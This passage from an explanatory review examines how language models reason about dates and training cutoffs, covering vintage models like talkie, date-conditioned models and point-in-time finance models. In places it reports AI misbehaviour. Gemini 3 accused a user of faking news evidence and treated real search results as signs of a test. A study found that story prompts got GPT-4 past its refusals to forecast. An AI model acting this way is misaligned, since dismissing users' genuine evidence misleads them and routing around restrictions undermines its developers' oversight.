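The model recognises no papers from after its cutoff, real or fabricated, so failing to recognise one is not evidence that it is fabricated, and the probability stays at 50%. A model that treated every unfamiliar paper as fabricated, whatever its date, would flag 40% of the real older papers and all of the real newer ones. GPT-5.1's behaviour seems to fall between these two policies. It may have ignored the date its training data ends instead of reasoning from it. Changing only the dates on obscure papers would help distinguish between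 the explanations.

When the prompt reminded models of their cutoff, they flagged fewer recent papers, mostly because they declined to judge, which is sensible for an event predictor with no evidence. Even without the reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers, almost the same rates as for older ones. These two models have late cutoffs, so they may have trained on the papers. A test of whether Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title suggested that memory wasn't the explanation, but Kim and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

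### What year a model writes from

Verb tense shows more directly what end date a model has learned. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models without chat training the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year in which the past tense was no longer more likely was, on average, within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. For the two OLMo2 models, whose training data is public, the probabilities also closely matched how often each year appeared with each tense in that data.

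The end date a model learns is blurred, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. For example, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes the cutoff of a model trained on classical Chinese texts from before 1840 as "a ramp, not a step". The ramp begins early because the court chronicles in the data end in 1820, and officials compiled the next reign's chronicles only in 1856. A model's own statement about its cutoff is not a reliable guide either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, in line with the cutoff xAI gives, but the model's own answer was November 2023. Grok-4 began refusing questions about later events, so its training to decline such questions may have contributed to the apparent boundary.

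Telling a model the current year can have little effect on the tense it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo2 model to use a system prompt that states the current year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. Asked for the year, the model gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but its verbs changed tense at that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the stated year and changed tense at the right point for 53.3% of the years.

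An event predictor told that it is 2035 would write "In 2030 there was", and so would a record predictor continuing a novel set in 2035. A model that still writes "In 2030 there will be" is probably following a simple association between year numbers and verb tenses. It might then correctly state that the year is 2035 but otherwise write as if it were 2025.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept responding that the year was still 2024. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch report available on BusinessGhana, describes the exchange. When Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and search results, it responded that he had uploaded AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy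 then noticed that he had not switched on the search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news, corrected the date and apologised.

An event predictor should not have given such a high probability to the year being 2024. Developers usually release a model months after its cutoff and people keep using it for a year or more, so almost every conversation with a model happens after its training data ends. Gemini's best estimate of the date should have been later than its cutoff, even without evidence. Gemini's rejection of the articles is closer to what we would expect from a record predictor whose data contained no genuine article from 2025.

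Search did not solve the problem completely. In February 2026, a user posted some of Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning described real search results from 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Elsewhere it supposed that the user wanted a forecast or had set up a fictional scenario. A record predictor would consider much the same explanations for an article dated 2035. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the model could evidently use documents it took to be invented.

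Missing tools explain part of this behavior. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of the earlier Gemini 2.5 reported that the ordinary web version gave the right date while the developer version kept giving the year as 2024. One commenter attributed the difference to the web version's search and other tools. Without a clock or a search engine, any model may get the year wrong. But missing tools don't explain why Gemini 3 rejected evidence that it was wrong, or why it still expressed suspicion when it had both search results and the date.

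Training on evaluations could explain the suspicion. Developers train and test models in artificial settings with made-up documents, dates and search results. If Gemini's training included many of these, "this is a test" would be a good guess about an odd input. This would still be a kind of record prediction, but the recording process would be the artificial settings instead of the web. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a commentary written at the model's release, contends that its strong benchmark results came with drawbacks. That claim is compatible with this explanation but isn't about dates.

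Google may also have trained Gemini to resist malicious instructions, which often come with false claims about the situation. A model trained this way might distrust any surprising document, whatever its date. Researchers could test this by showing Gemini real search results from 2026, the same results with the dates changed to 2023, and false but equally surprising stories dated before its cutoff. An end date is the better explanation if Gemini's suspicion depends on the date, while training against manipulation is the better explanation if it depends on how surprising the story is. Google could also repeat the test on the model before chat training.

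Other chatbots have made similar mistakes, often because they didn't search. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, and Perplexity said that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered correctly two days later, after a web search, and attributes the earlier failure to the software that decides when to search. An event predictor that doesn't search would start with a low probability for the capture, but it should raise that probability when somebody asks about it and should not rule out events after its cutoff.

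### Past and future inside the model

A model could have information about when something happened even if its output doesn't reflect it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the publication dates of New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, using the internal activity of Llama 2 models as they read the headlines. The probes accounted for 75% of the variation in dates for the largest model and 56% for the smallest. Leaving a whole year out of the probe's training data made its predictions for that year only slightly worse.

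But headlines contain many clues to their dates, such as a president's name. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) estimates how well a headline's spelling alone predicts its date, and how much better a predictor could do with the full text. Probes of activity in the larger model it examined made up about half of that difference. So the probes found more than spelling, though less than their raw scores suggest.

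All of these headlines date from before Llama 2's cutoff, so they can't show whether a model registers that an event lies beyond it. Van Adrichem and colleagues came closer to testing this by using years. They found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activity that links a year to a tense. When they replaced the activity along that direction with activity from a prompt about another year, the verb tense changed to match. But in the early layers, this also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the direction may reflect the size of a number more than a belief about time. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) reports steering a model's language along a continuous curve of historical periods, a richer structure than a single direction.

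A test of the cutoff itself would have to compare headlines from before and after it. Later headlines contain names and events that are not in the training data, so a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar text. Invented headlines about earlier years would be a useful control, because a probe that classified those as future headlines too would be detecting unfamiliarity.

### Asking for a forecast or for an article

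Someone who wants to know about 2035 can ask a model for a probability instead of an article. The correct outputs differ, even for a model that accepts the date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will land on Mars by 2035, and that 5% of articles published that year would mention the landing if it had happened. Suppose also that 60% of documents written by 2025 but dated 2035 mention a landing, because so many are science fiction.

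| Predictor | What it estimates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Event predictor | People have landed on Mars | 10% |
| Record predictor that accepts the date | An article from 2035 mentions a landing | 0.5% |
| Record predictor with an end date in 2025 | A document dated 2035 mentions a landing | 60% |

Persuading a record predictor that the date is real therefore replaces a novelist with a journalist, and a journalist's article still isn't a forecast.

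An article also reports an outcome where a forecast gives a probability. The usual measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event has probability p, forecasting p has an expected score of p(1 − p). Suppose a model instead writes n articles, each of which reports the event with probability p, and the reader uses the share that report it as a forecast. The expected score becomes

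p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/n)

So relying on a single article doubles the expected score, and averaging five raises it by 20%, even if the model's knowledge is perfect.

In an early experiment, asking for stories worked better than asking direct questions. *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested GPT-4, whose stated training cutoff was then September 2021, in mid-2023 on events of 2022. In stories set after the Academy Awards, the model named the actual Best Actor winner in every trial and the actual Best Actress winner in 42%, but it failed on Best Picture. Direct questions often did worse than random guessing. The model refused to forecast inflation and unemployment when asked directly, but it gave figures when asked to write a scene in which the Federal Reserve chairman recited them.

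Those refusals suggest another possible explanation for why the stories worked. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged the model from making predictions. If so, a story may have avoided the restriction without improving the forecast. Data from after the official cutoff could also have helped, but no type of prompt produced the winner of the 2022 college basketball championship, which later data would have contained.

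When they told the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, its inflation figures became less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with good event prediction, because the invasion was real and relevant. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes makes models' forecasts worse, partly because they overweight rumors and the latest events.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared the two methods on models that were willing to forecast. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and concerned events in the second half of 2024, after the models' cutoffs. In the direct version, the model considered what might raise or lower the probability and then gave its estimate. In the other version, it wrote a script in which two famous forecasters discussed the question on the day the answer became known.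 Both versions included the same news summaries. The table shows Brier scores for the median of five answers.

| Model | Direct forecast | Script set in the future |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Direct forecasts were better than scripts for most models, and Qwen3-235B's small advantage with scripts could easily be chance. This supports the view that the main effect of GPT-4's stories was to avoid refusals. Reporting outcomes instead of probabilities probably can't explain the whole difference. With five answers averaged, it should raise a well-calibrated model's score by at most 20%, but o3's rose by 46%.

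However, the scripts differed from the direct forecasts in more than their date. Lu insisted in the prompt that the two forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise some scripts had them sigh over a mistaken prediction. A record predictor might well write such a scene, since people looking back on forecasts often discuss the errors. But describing the forecasters as perfect could also have made the models overconfident. Asking for the same script with today's date and with the later one would show how much the date contributes.

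### Training in time order and attaching true dates

Hubinger and colleagues think that developers could probably train models to predict the future even if models don't do so by default. One method is to train on documents in date order. At every point the model has seen only the past and has to predict what people write next, so a prompt dated just after the cutoff poses the same kind of task. The recording process it learns has no fixed end date, because the latest date in its data has moved forward throughout training.

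The weakness of this method is the length of its steps. Ten years of data provide about 3,650 steps if training advances a day at a time, but only nine if it advances a year at a time. A prompt dated 2035 requires a jump of about ten years, longer than any of these steps. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably chain many short predictions together, but they are less confident that a model would make a long jump directly. In a chain, though, errors in each prediction would carry over into the next.

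It is difficult to get the same benefit by giving a finished model old events as forecasting exercises. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model has already memorised many of the outcomes, so the exercises reward recall and teach little about forecasting. Events after the cutoff avoid that problem but cover only a short period, and a model trained on them may do badly when conditions change, as in an economic downturn. Training in time order gives the model each event before its outcome, if the dates are right.

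The other remedy is to attach the true date and web address to every training document. A novel or joke written in 2024 and set in 2035 is then labeled 2024, so a 2035 label no longer suggests fiction or a joke. Suppose that, in the earlier example, only one document in 100 billion is falsely labeled 2035. For a model that gives a one-in-a-billion chance that collection continued until 2036, the probability that the article is genuine rises from 0.15% to 75%. For a model that is certain collection stopped in 2025, that probability remains zero, and the label must be a mistake.

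Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may still treat labels as possibly false, since a label is only another record. They recommend that developers commit to using accurate labels in training and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. Users could still put a false future date in a prompt, as long as no such prompt ever entered the training data. Collections of prompts on the web may make that condition hard to meet.

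Labels would also make a better authenticity test possible. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting them at random points in the training documents. Researchers could then show the model an article headed 2035, add the marker that opens a label and read off the date the model predicts. If it predicts 2025, it is treating the article as fabricated in the present day. This test avoids asking the model whether the article is authentic, because chat training could affect the answer.

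Even a correct label gives only the date of the document. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), which describes models trained with the date of each text, notes that a news article may cover events from other periods. In its news data, only 2.1% of sentences mentioned the year of publication. An article labeled 2035 could be about 1990, so a user who wants a forecast for 2035 would still have to specify that the article is about events in 2035.

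Both remedies depend on accurate dates, which are hard to guarantee for web pages that people edit after publication. If someone adds a paragraph in June to an article still labeled March, the model is trained as if writers in March knew what happened in June. Because of this risk, Lu collected the news for 130 of her questions on the day each question opened.

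## Language models trained only on old text

If a language model's training data ends in 1930, researchers can check its predictions against almost a century of later events now, whereas they would have to wait until 2035 to score a forecast for that year. They can also check the predictions against what people wrote at the time, because libraries hold newspapers as well as official statistics. In principle, they could score the same model once as a predictor of events and once as a predictor of records.

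Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute for training one only on old text. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) explains that once a model has seen an outcome in training, a correct forecast of it is equally consistent with skill and memory. In the paper's tests, models told to respect an earlier cutoff still recalled economic figures accurately. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question.

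In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans calls a model "vintage" if it is trained only on data from before a chosen date. One of his examples is a model whose training data stops in 2019. Researchers could test whether it expected a pandemic and how well it forecast the next few months as evidence came in.

### Surprise at events after 1930

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, which they believed was the largest vintage model so far (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

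To see how the model handled its future, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times's "On This Day" feature and measured how surprising talkie found each one:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / length of the description in bytes

Average surprise is the log loss on the whole description of an event, divided by the description's length so that long and short descriptions are comparable. It rose for events after 1930, most of all in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Levine and colleagues call this an early attempt to measure how well a vintage model anticipates the future.

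Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913* on several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, whose data ends in 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. Talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones, a difference of about 47 bits for a 100-byte description. The surprise of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, stayed nearly flat across the centuries, declining slightly. The later descriptions are therefore no harder to predict for a model trained on text from the whole period.

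Llama's surprise rose 42% after its own cutoff in 2023, from 0.855 to 1.214, almost the same increase as talkie's 41%. English can't have changed much in two years, so events and people the model hasn't read about may be enough to cause a jump this large. But only 38 of the events happened after Llama's cutoff, too few to confirm this.

### What else makes a description surprising

Bits per byte is a score for text, so it measures how well a model predicts records. If we assume that a description appears only when the event has happened, its surprise has three parts:

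−log₂ p(description) = −log₂ p(event) − log₂ p(selection | event) − log₂ p(wording | event, selection)

A description's total surprise, measured in bits, comes from the event happening, an editor selecting it for the list, and the wording of the description. Only the first part depends on the forecast of the event. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000, which adds 10 bits, and that selection adds 7 bits and wording adds 130. Perfect foresight would reduce the total from 147 bits to 137, or by 7%. A model could therefore forecast the twentieth century very well and still have a total almost as high as that of a model that forecast it badly.

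The other two parts can rise after 1930 for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Descriptions of later events contain words and names that hardly existed in 1930. Editors also chose the events decades afterwards, when they knew which ones had mattered, and described them in modern prose. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the scored text also included the year. If a model gave "1962" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a familiar year 1 in 50, that difference alone would add 7.6 bits. For a 110-byte text, this is about 0.07 bits per byte, or about a seventh of talkie's increase.

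Wording alone can change the probabilities a model assigns. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice problems about everyday activities in old-fashioned English, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed, so its scores may depend less on style than the other models' scores do.

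In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of training data when models had to choose between authentic historical answers and wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions about texts from 1831 to 1930, talkie gave the highest probability to an authentic answer 39.5% of the time. A "modern twin" with the same architecture, which Levine and colleagues had trained on web text, did so 18.2% of the time. Some modern models did worse than random guessing, because the answers were long enough that their style affected the probabilities more than their content did.

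The best control would be to pair each real event with an invented one in the same words. "Truman defeats Dewey" describes the American presidential election of 1948, and "Dewey defeats Truman" describes an outcome that didn't happen. Both sentences contain the same names and the same verb, so the difference in their surprise is mostly the model's odds on the two outcomes:

log₂ [p(real description) / p(invented description)] = log₂ (odds of the real outcome) + log₂ (ratio of reporting rates)

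If the real sentence is 3 bits less surprising, and writers would have reported either result equally often, the model gives the real outcome 8 times the probability of the other. For a model that cannot predict the events, the difference in surprise should average about zero over many such pairs, even if the sentences use modern vocabulary. Word order still matters a little, since a better-known name may be more likely to come first, but a second set of pairs with the order reversed ("Dewey loses to Truman") would help remove that effect. Neither Levine's nor Luo's published results include such pairs.

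The reporting rates in the formula matter too. Newspapers report an election whoever wins, but they rarely report a flight unless it crashes, so questions about flights after 1930 could distinguish the two predictors. Researchers could ask a vintage model what share of flights in 1950 would crash, and also measure how often it continues the opening of a 1950 news item about a flight with a crash. They could check the first result against accident statistics and the second against newspaper archives.

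### Text with the wrong date

These tests work only if the training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed laws from the New Deal, his program against the Depression, though it got some of their dates wrong. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. But in one run by Luo and colleagues, the larger model's chat version also dated the New Deal to 1933. Levine and colleagues add that the larger model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

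Later facts can get into old text when a library's catalogue gives a modern document an early date, or when an old book comes with a later editor's introduction and footnotes. A classifier trained to recognise documents with anachronistic phrases missed some of them.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to likely sources. Their largest collection gave each publication one main date, and for journals and other serials this could be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed a filter for 1913. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, and one of its volumes mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

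Leaks seem to be rare, at least among well-known events. Luo and colleagues described 1,744 events to each model and asked what it could add. Talkie's chat version added a correct detail for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones, and it never gave both a correct detail and the right year for a later event. Some of the 0.9% may be lucky guesses. But the test may also miss some leaks, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents, and talkie often fails to recall even events that it should have read about many times.

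Even a few leaks could distort the surprise test. Talkie's data apparently included text about the 1930s and 1940s, which would make events from those decades less surprising than they should be. This may partly explain why surprise rose most in the 1950s and 1960s. New vocabulary, such as words for space travel, could also explain it.

Leaks also affect what a record predictor should infer from a date. Suppose talkie's data contains 20 stories and jokes set in 1936 and 200 misfiled newspapers actually from 1936. A record predictor should then give an article dated 1936 a 200/220, or 91%, probability of being genuine, even though its developers intended its data to end in 1930. These leaked newspapers would help a researcher who wants the model to accept later dates, but they would spoil the forecasting test.

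The software that turns scanned pages into text is also part of talkie's recording process. Conventional software garbles words. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, so the researchers are developing their own transcription software.

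Training a vintage model to chat can add more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in lists, as a website might. Luo and colleagues instead accepted only training answers whose words appeared in a pre-1913 source text or in a small set of function words such as "the" and "this". For a test of forecasting, the version without chat training is safer.

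No filter can remove what Evans calls the "shadow of the future". Archives keep what later generations care about, so they are more likely to preserve the letters of an unknown young politician who later becomes president. Even if every letter is correctly dated, a model trained on the collection could pick up a hint of who would become important. Evans expects this leakage to be small enough for the models to be useful.

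Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, they still offered only the 13-billion-parameter model on their website.

### Models that take a date as input

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff doesn't teach it to tell earlier decades apart. Underwood and colleagues asked models to write in the style of particular years and used a classifier to date the results. On average, it dated text from talkie's chat version 12.6 years too late, compared with 4.0 years for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on modern text. Talkie's training data probably contains more text from the later decades before its cutoff, which may have shifted its style towards them.

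Evans also suggests training a model on dated documents from every period, so that a user can ask for text from a particular year. The time-aware models of 2021, described in the previous section, were trained this way on news. Because such a model is also trained on documents from later years, its answers about a given year may contain anachronisms.

Duderstadt and Helm (2026) ran into this problem in *A Model of the Language Process* and devised a partial solution. Their model, TLM-1, fills in blanks. They trained it on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with a token for the year at the start of each text. They hid parts of the text, and 90% of the time they also hid the year, so the model had to predict it. The dated text was too little to train a model from scratch, so they started from an existing model trained on undated text.

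When they gave TLM-1 a year and the sentence "President ___ made a speech today", it preferred "Obama" whatever the year. They attribute this to the original model or to an imbalance in the training data. Their method starts from Bayes' rule, where F is the word in the blank, C is the rest of the sentence and T is the year:

P(F | C, T) = P(T | F, C) / P(T | C) × P(F | C)

The last factor is the probability the model gives the word when it has no information about the year. The preference for Obama enters through this factor, so the method replaces it by giving equal probability to each of the model's most likely words for the blank, four in this case. Limiting the choice to likely words excludes words that suit the year but make no sense in the sentence.

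Next they estimate P(T | F, C) by putting one of the names in the blank, hiding only the year, and reading the probability the model gives each year. For P(T | C), they hide both the name and the year. Dividing by this second estimate corrects for clues in the rest of the sentence. If the sentence were "President ___ tweeted today", the word "tweeted" would point to the 2010s regardless of the name, and the division would cancel that effect.

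The table gives an example for the year 1995, with invented figures. The model's original preference is 97% for Obama and 1% for each of the others.

| Name | Chance that the sentence is from 1995, given the name | Result with the original preference | Result with equal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 10% | 16% | 71% |
| Bush | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| Obama | 0.5% | 78% | 4% |
| Trump | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |

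With equal preferences, TLM-1's results followed the presidents' terms in office. So the model had learned which period each name belonged to, although its direct answers didn't show this.

The method also detects changes in meaning. For many uses of a word, Duderstadt and Helm found which other words could have replaced it, and measured how strongly these substitutes separated into groups from different periods. In the 1990s the substitutes for "cell" came mostly from biology or places of confinement, and later ones related to phones. The median separation was about 0.2 for 50 words that had gained a new meaning, such as "tweet", and about 0.02 for the numbers from one to twenty. The difference is clear, but numbers are an easy comparison because their meanings hardly change.

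The method measures change in the record. It gives the candidate words equal probabilities and so ignores how common they are. The result therefore isn't a forecast of what someone will write, and it is even further from a forecast of what will happen. Duderstadt and Helm warn against applying the results to people whose language the collection may not represent. Yet they connect a fall in "The United States is a young country" with the aging of the US population. People usually call a country young because it was founded recently, so writers may have stopped using the phrase for reasons unrelated to anyone's age.

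TLM-1's year tokens all started with the same internal representation, but after training they lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that extending the curve past 2019 would let the model forecast future language, but they have not tested this.

### A new model for every year

Another way to get many cutoffs is to train or save a separate model for each one. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built early models of this kind, known as point-in-time models, for research in economics and finance. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained larger ones with up to 4 billion parameters on as much as a trillion tokens of web text (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). They trained on the text in date order and saved a version after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. This is close to the training in time order that Hubinger and colleagues suggested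 for teaching models to predict the future.

The 2024 version of Kelly and colleagues' larger model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter as large. It nearly matched the larger Gemma on everyday physical reasoning but was 27 points behind on easy science questions. These results are less favorable than the team's claim that excluding later text reduces performance very little. They attribute most of the gap to the smaller scale of point-in-time models. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without training a larger point-in-time model.

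Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve smaller models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They point out that web documents in this kind of data are dated by when a program collected them. A page dated 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but not in 2016. Errors in these dates therefore don't let later text into a model, unlike the errors in catalogue dates that let text about the Civil Rights Act into a model of 1913.

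Such a series also allows a better surprise test than talkie alone. Researchers can give the same description of a 2018 event to the 2017 and 2018 models, which have the same design and nearly the same amount of data, so the wording and the choice of event can't explain a difference. Yan and colleagues report a clear reversal in surprise at each model's cutoff, which confirms that the cutoffs work. But the later model's training data may simply have included reports of the event, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the earlier model forecast it.

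Stock prices can be used to test forecasts without relying on written accounts of what happened. Yan and colleagues gave several models 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's stock. In the fair version of the test, each headline was rated by a model whose training text ended with the previous year. In the other version, the 2024 model rated headlines from every year, so it might have learned what happened next. The table shows how much the next day's return rose, in hundredths of a percentage point, when the rating rose by one standard deviation.

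| Model | No later text | With later text |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's 4-billion-parameter model | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| The same, with chat training | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| DatedGPT, with chat training | 28.3 | 33.0 |

Models that had seen no later text kept most of the predictive power, except the chat-trained version of Kelly's model, which was weak in both tests. Without later text, Kelly's original model did slightly better than the unrestricted Gemma 3 of the same size, which scored 26.9. Kelly and colleagues also report that investment portfolios based on their models' internal representations of news performed about as well as those based on models with access to later text.

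Yan and colleagues also measured what the later model's rating added to the earlier one's. For DatedGPT, the addition was 26.4 hundredths of a percentage point per standard deviation, which they interpret as the benefit of training on future text. But a second rating from any competent model would add something, because two imperfect ratings are usually better than one. The increase from 28.3 to 33.0 in the table is easier to interpret.

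These results show that a model trained only to predict text can produce ratings that help forecast prices it has never seen, but not that it predicts events. A record predictor would give the rating a commentator probably would, and commentators are often right about whether news is good. A better test would use headlines that commentators usually misjudge, such as reports of record profits that fell short of investors' expectations. An event predictor should rate those headlines as bad for the stock, while a record predictor should rate them as good if most commentators did. Yan's prompt also gives no date, so the results don't show whether a model whose data ends in 2015 treats a headline from 2016 as coming from that year.
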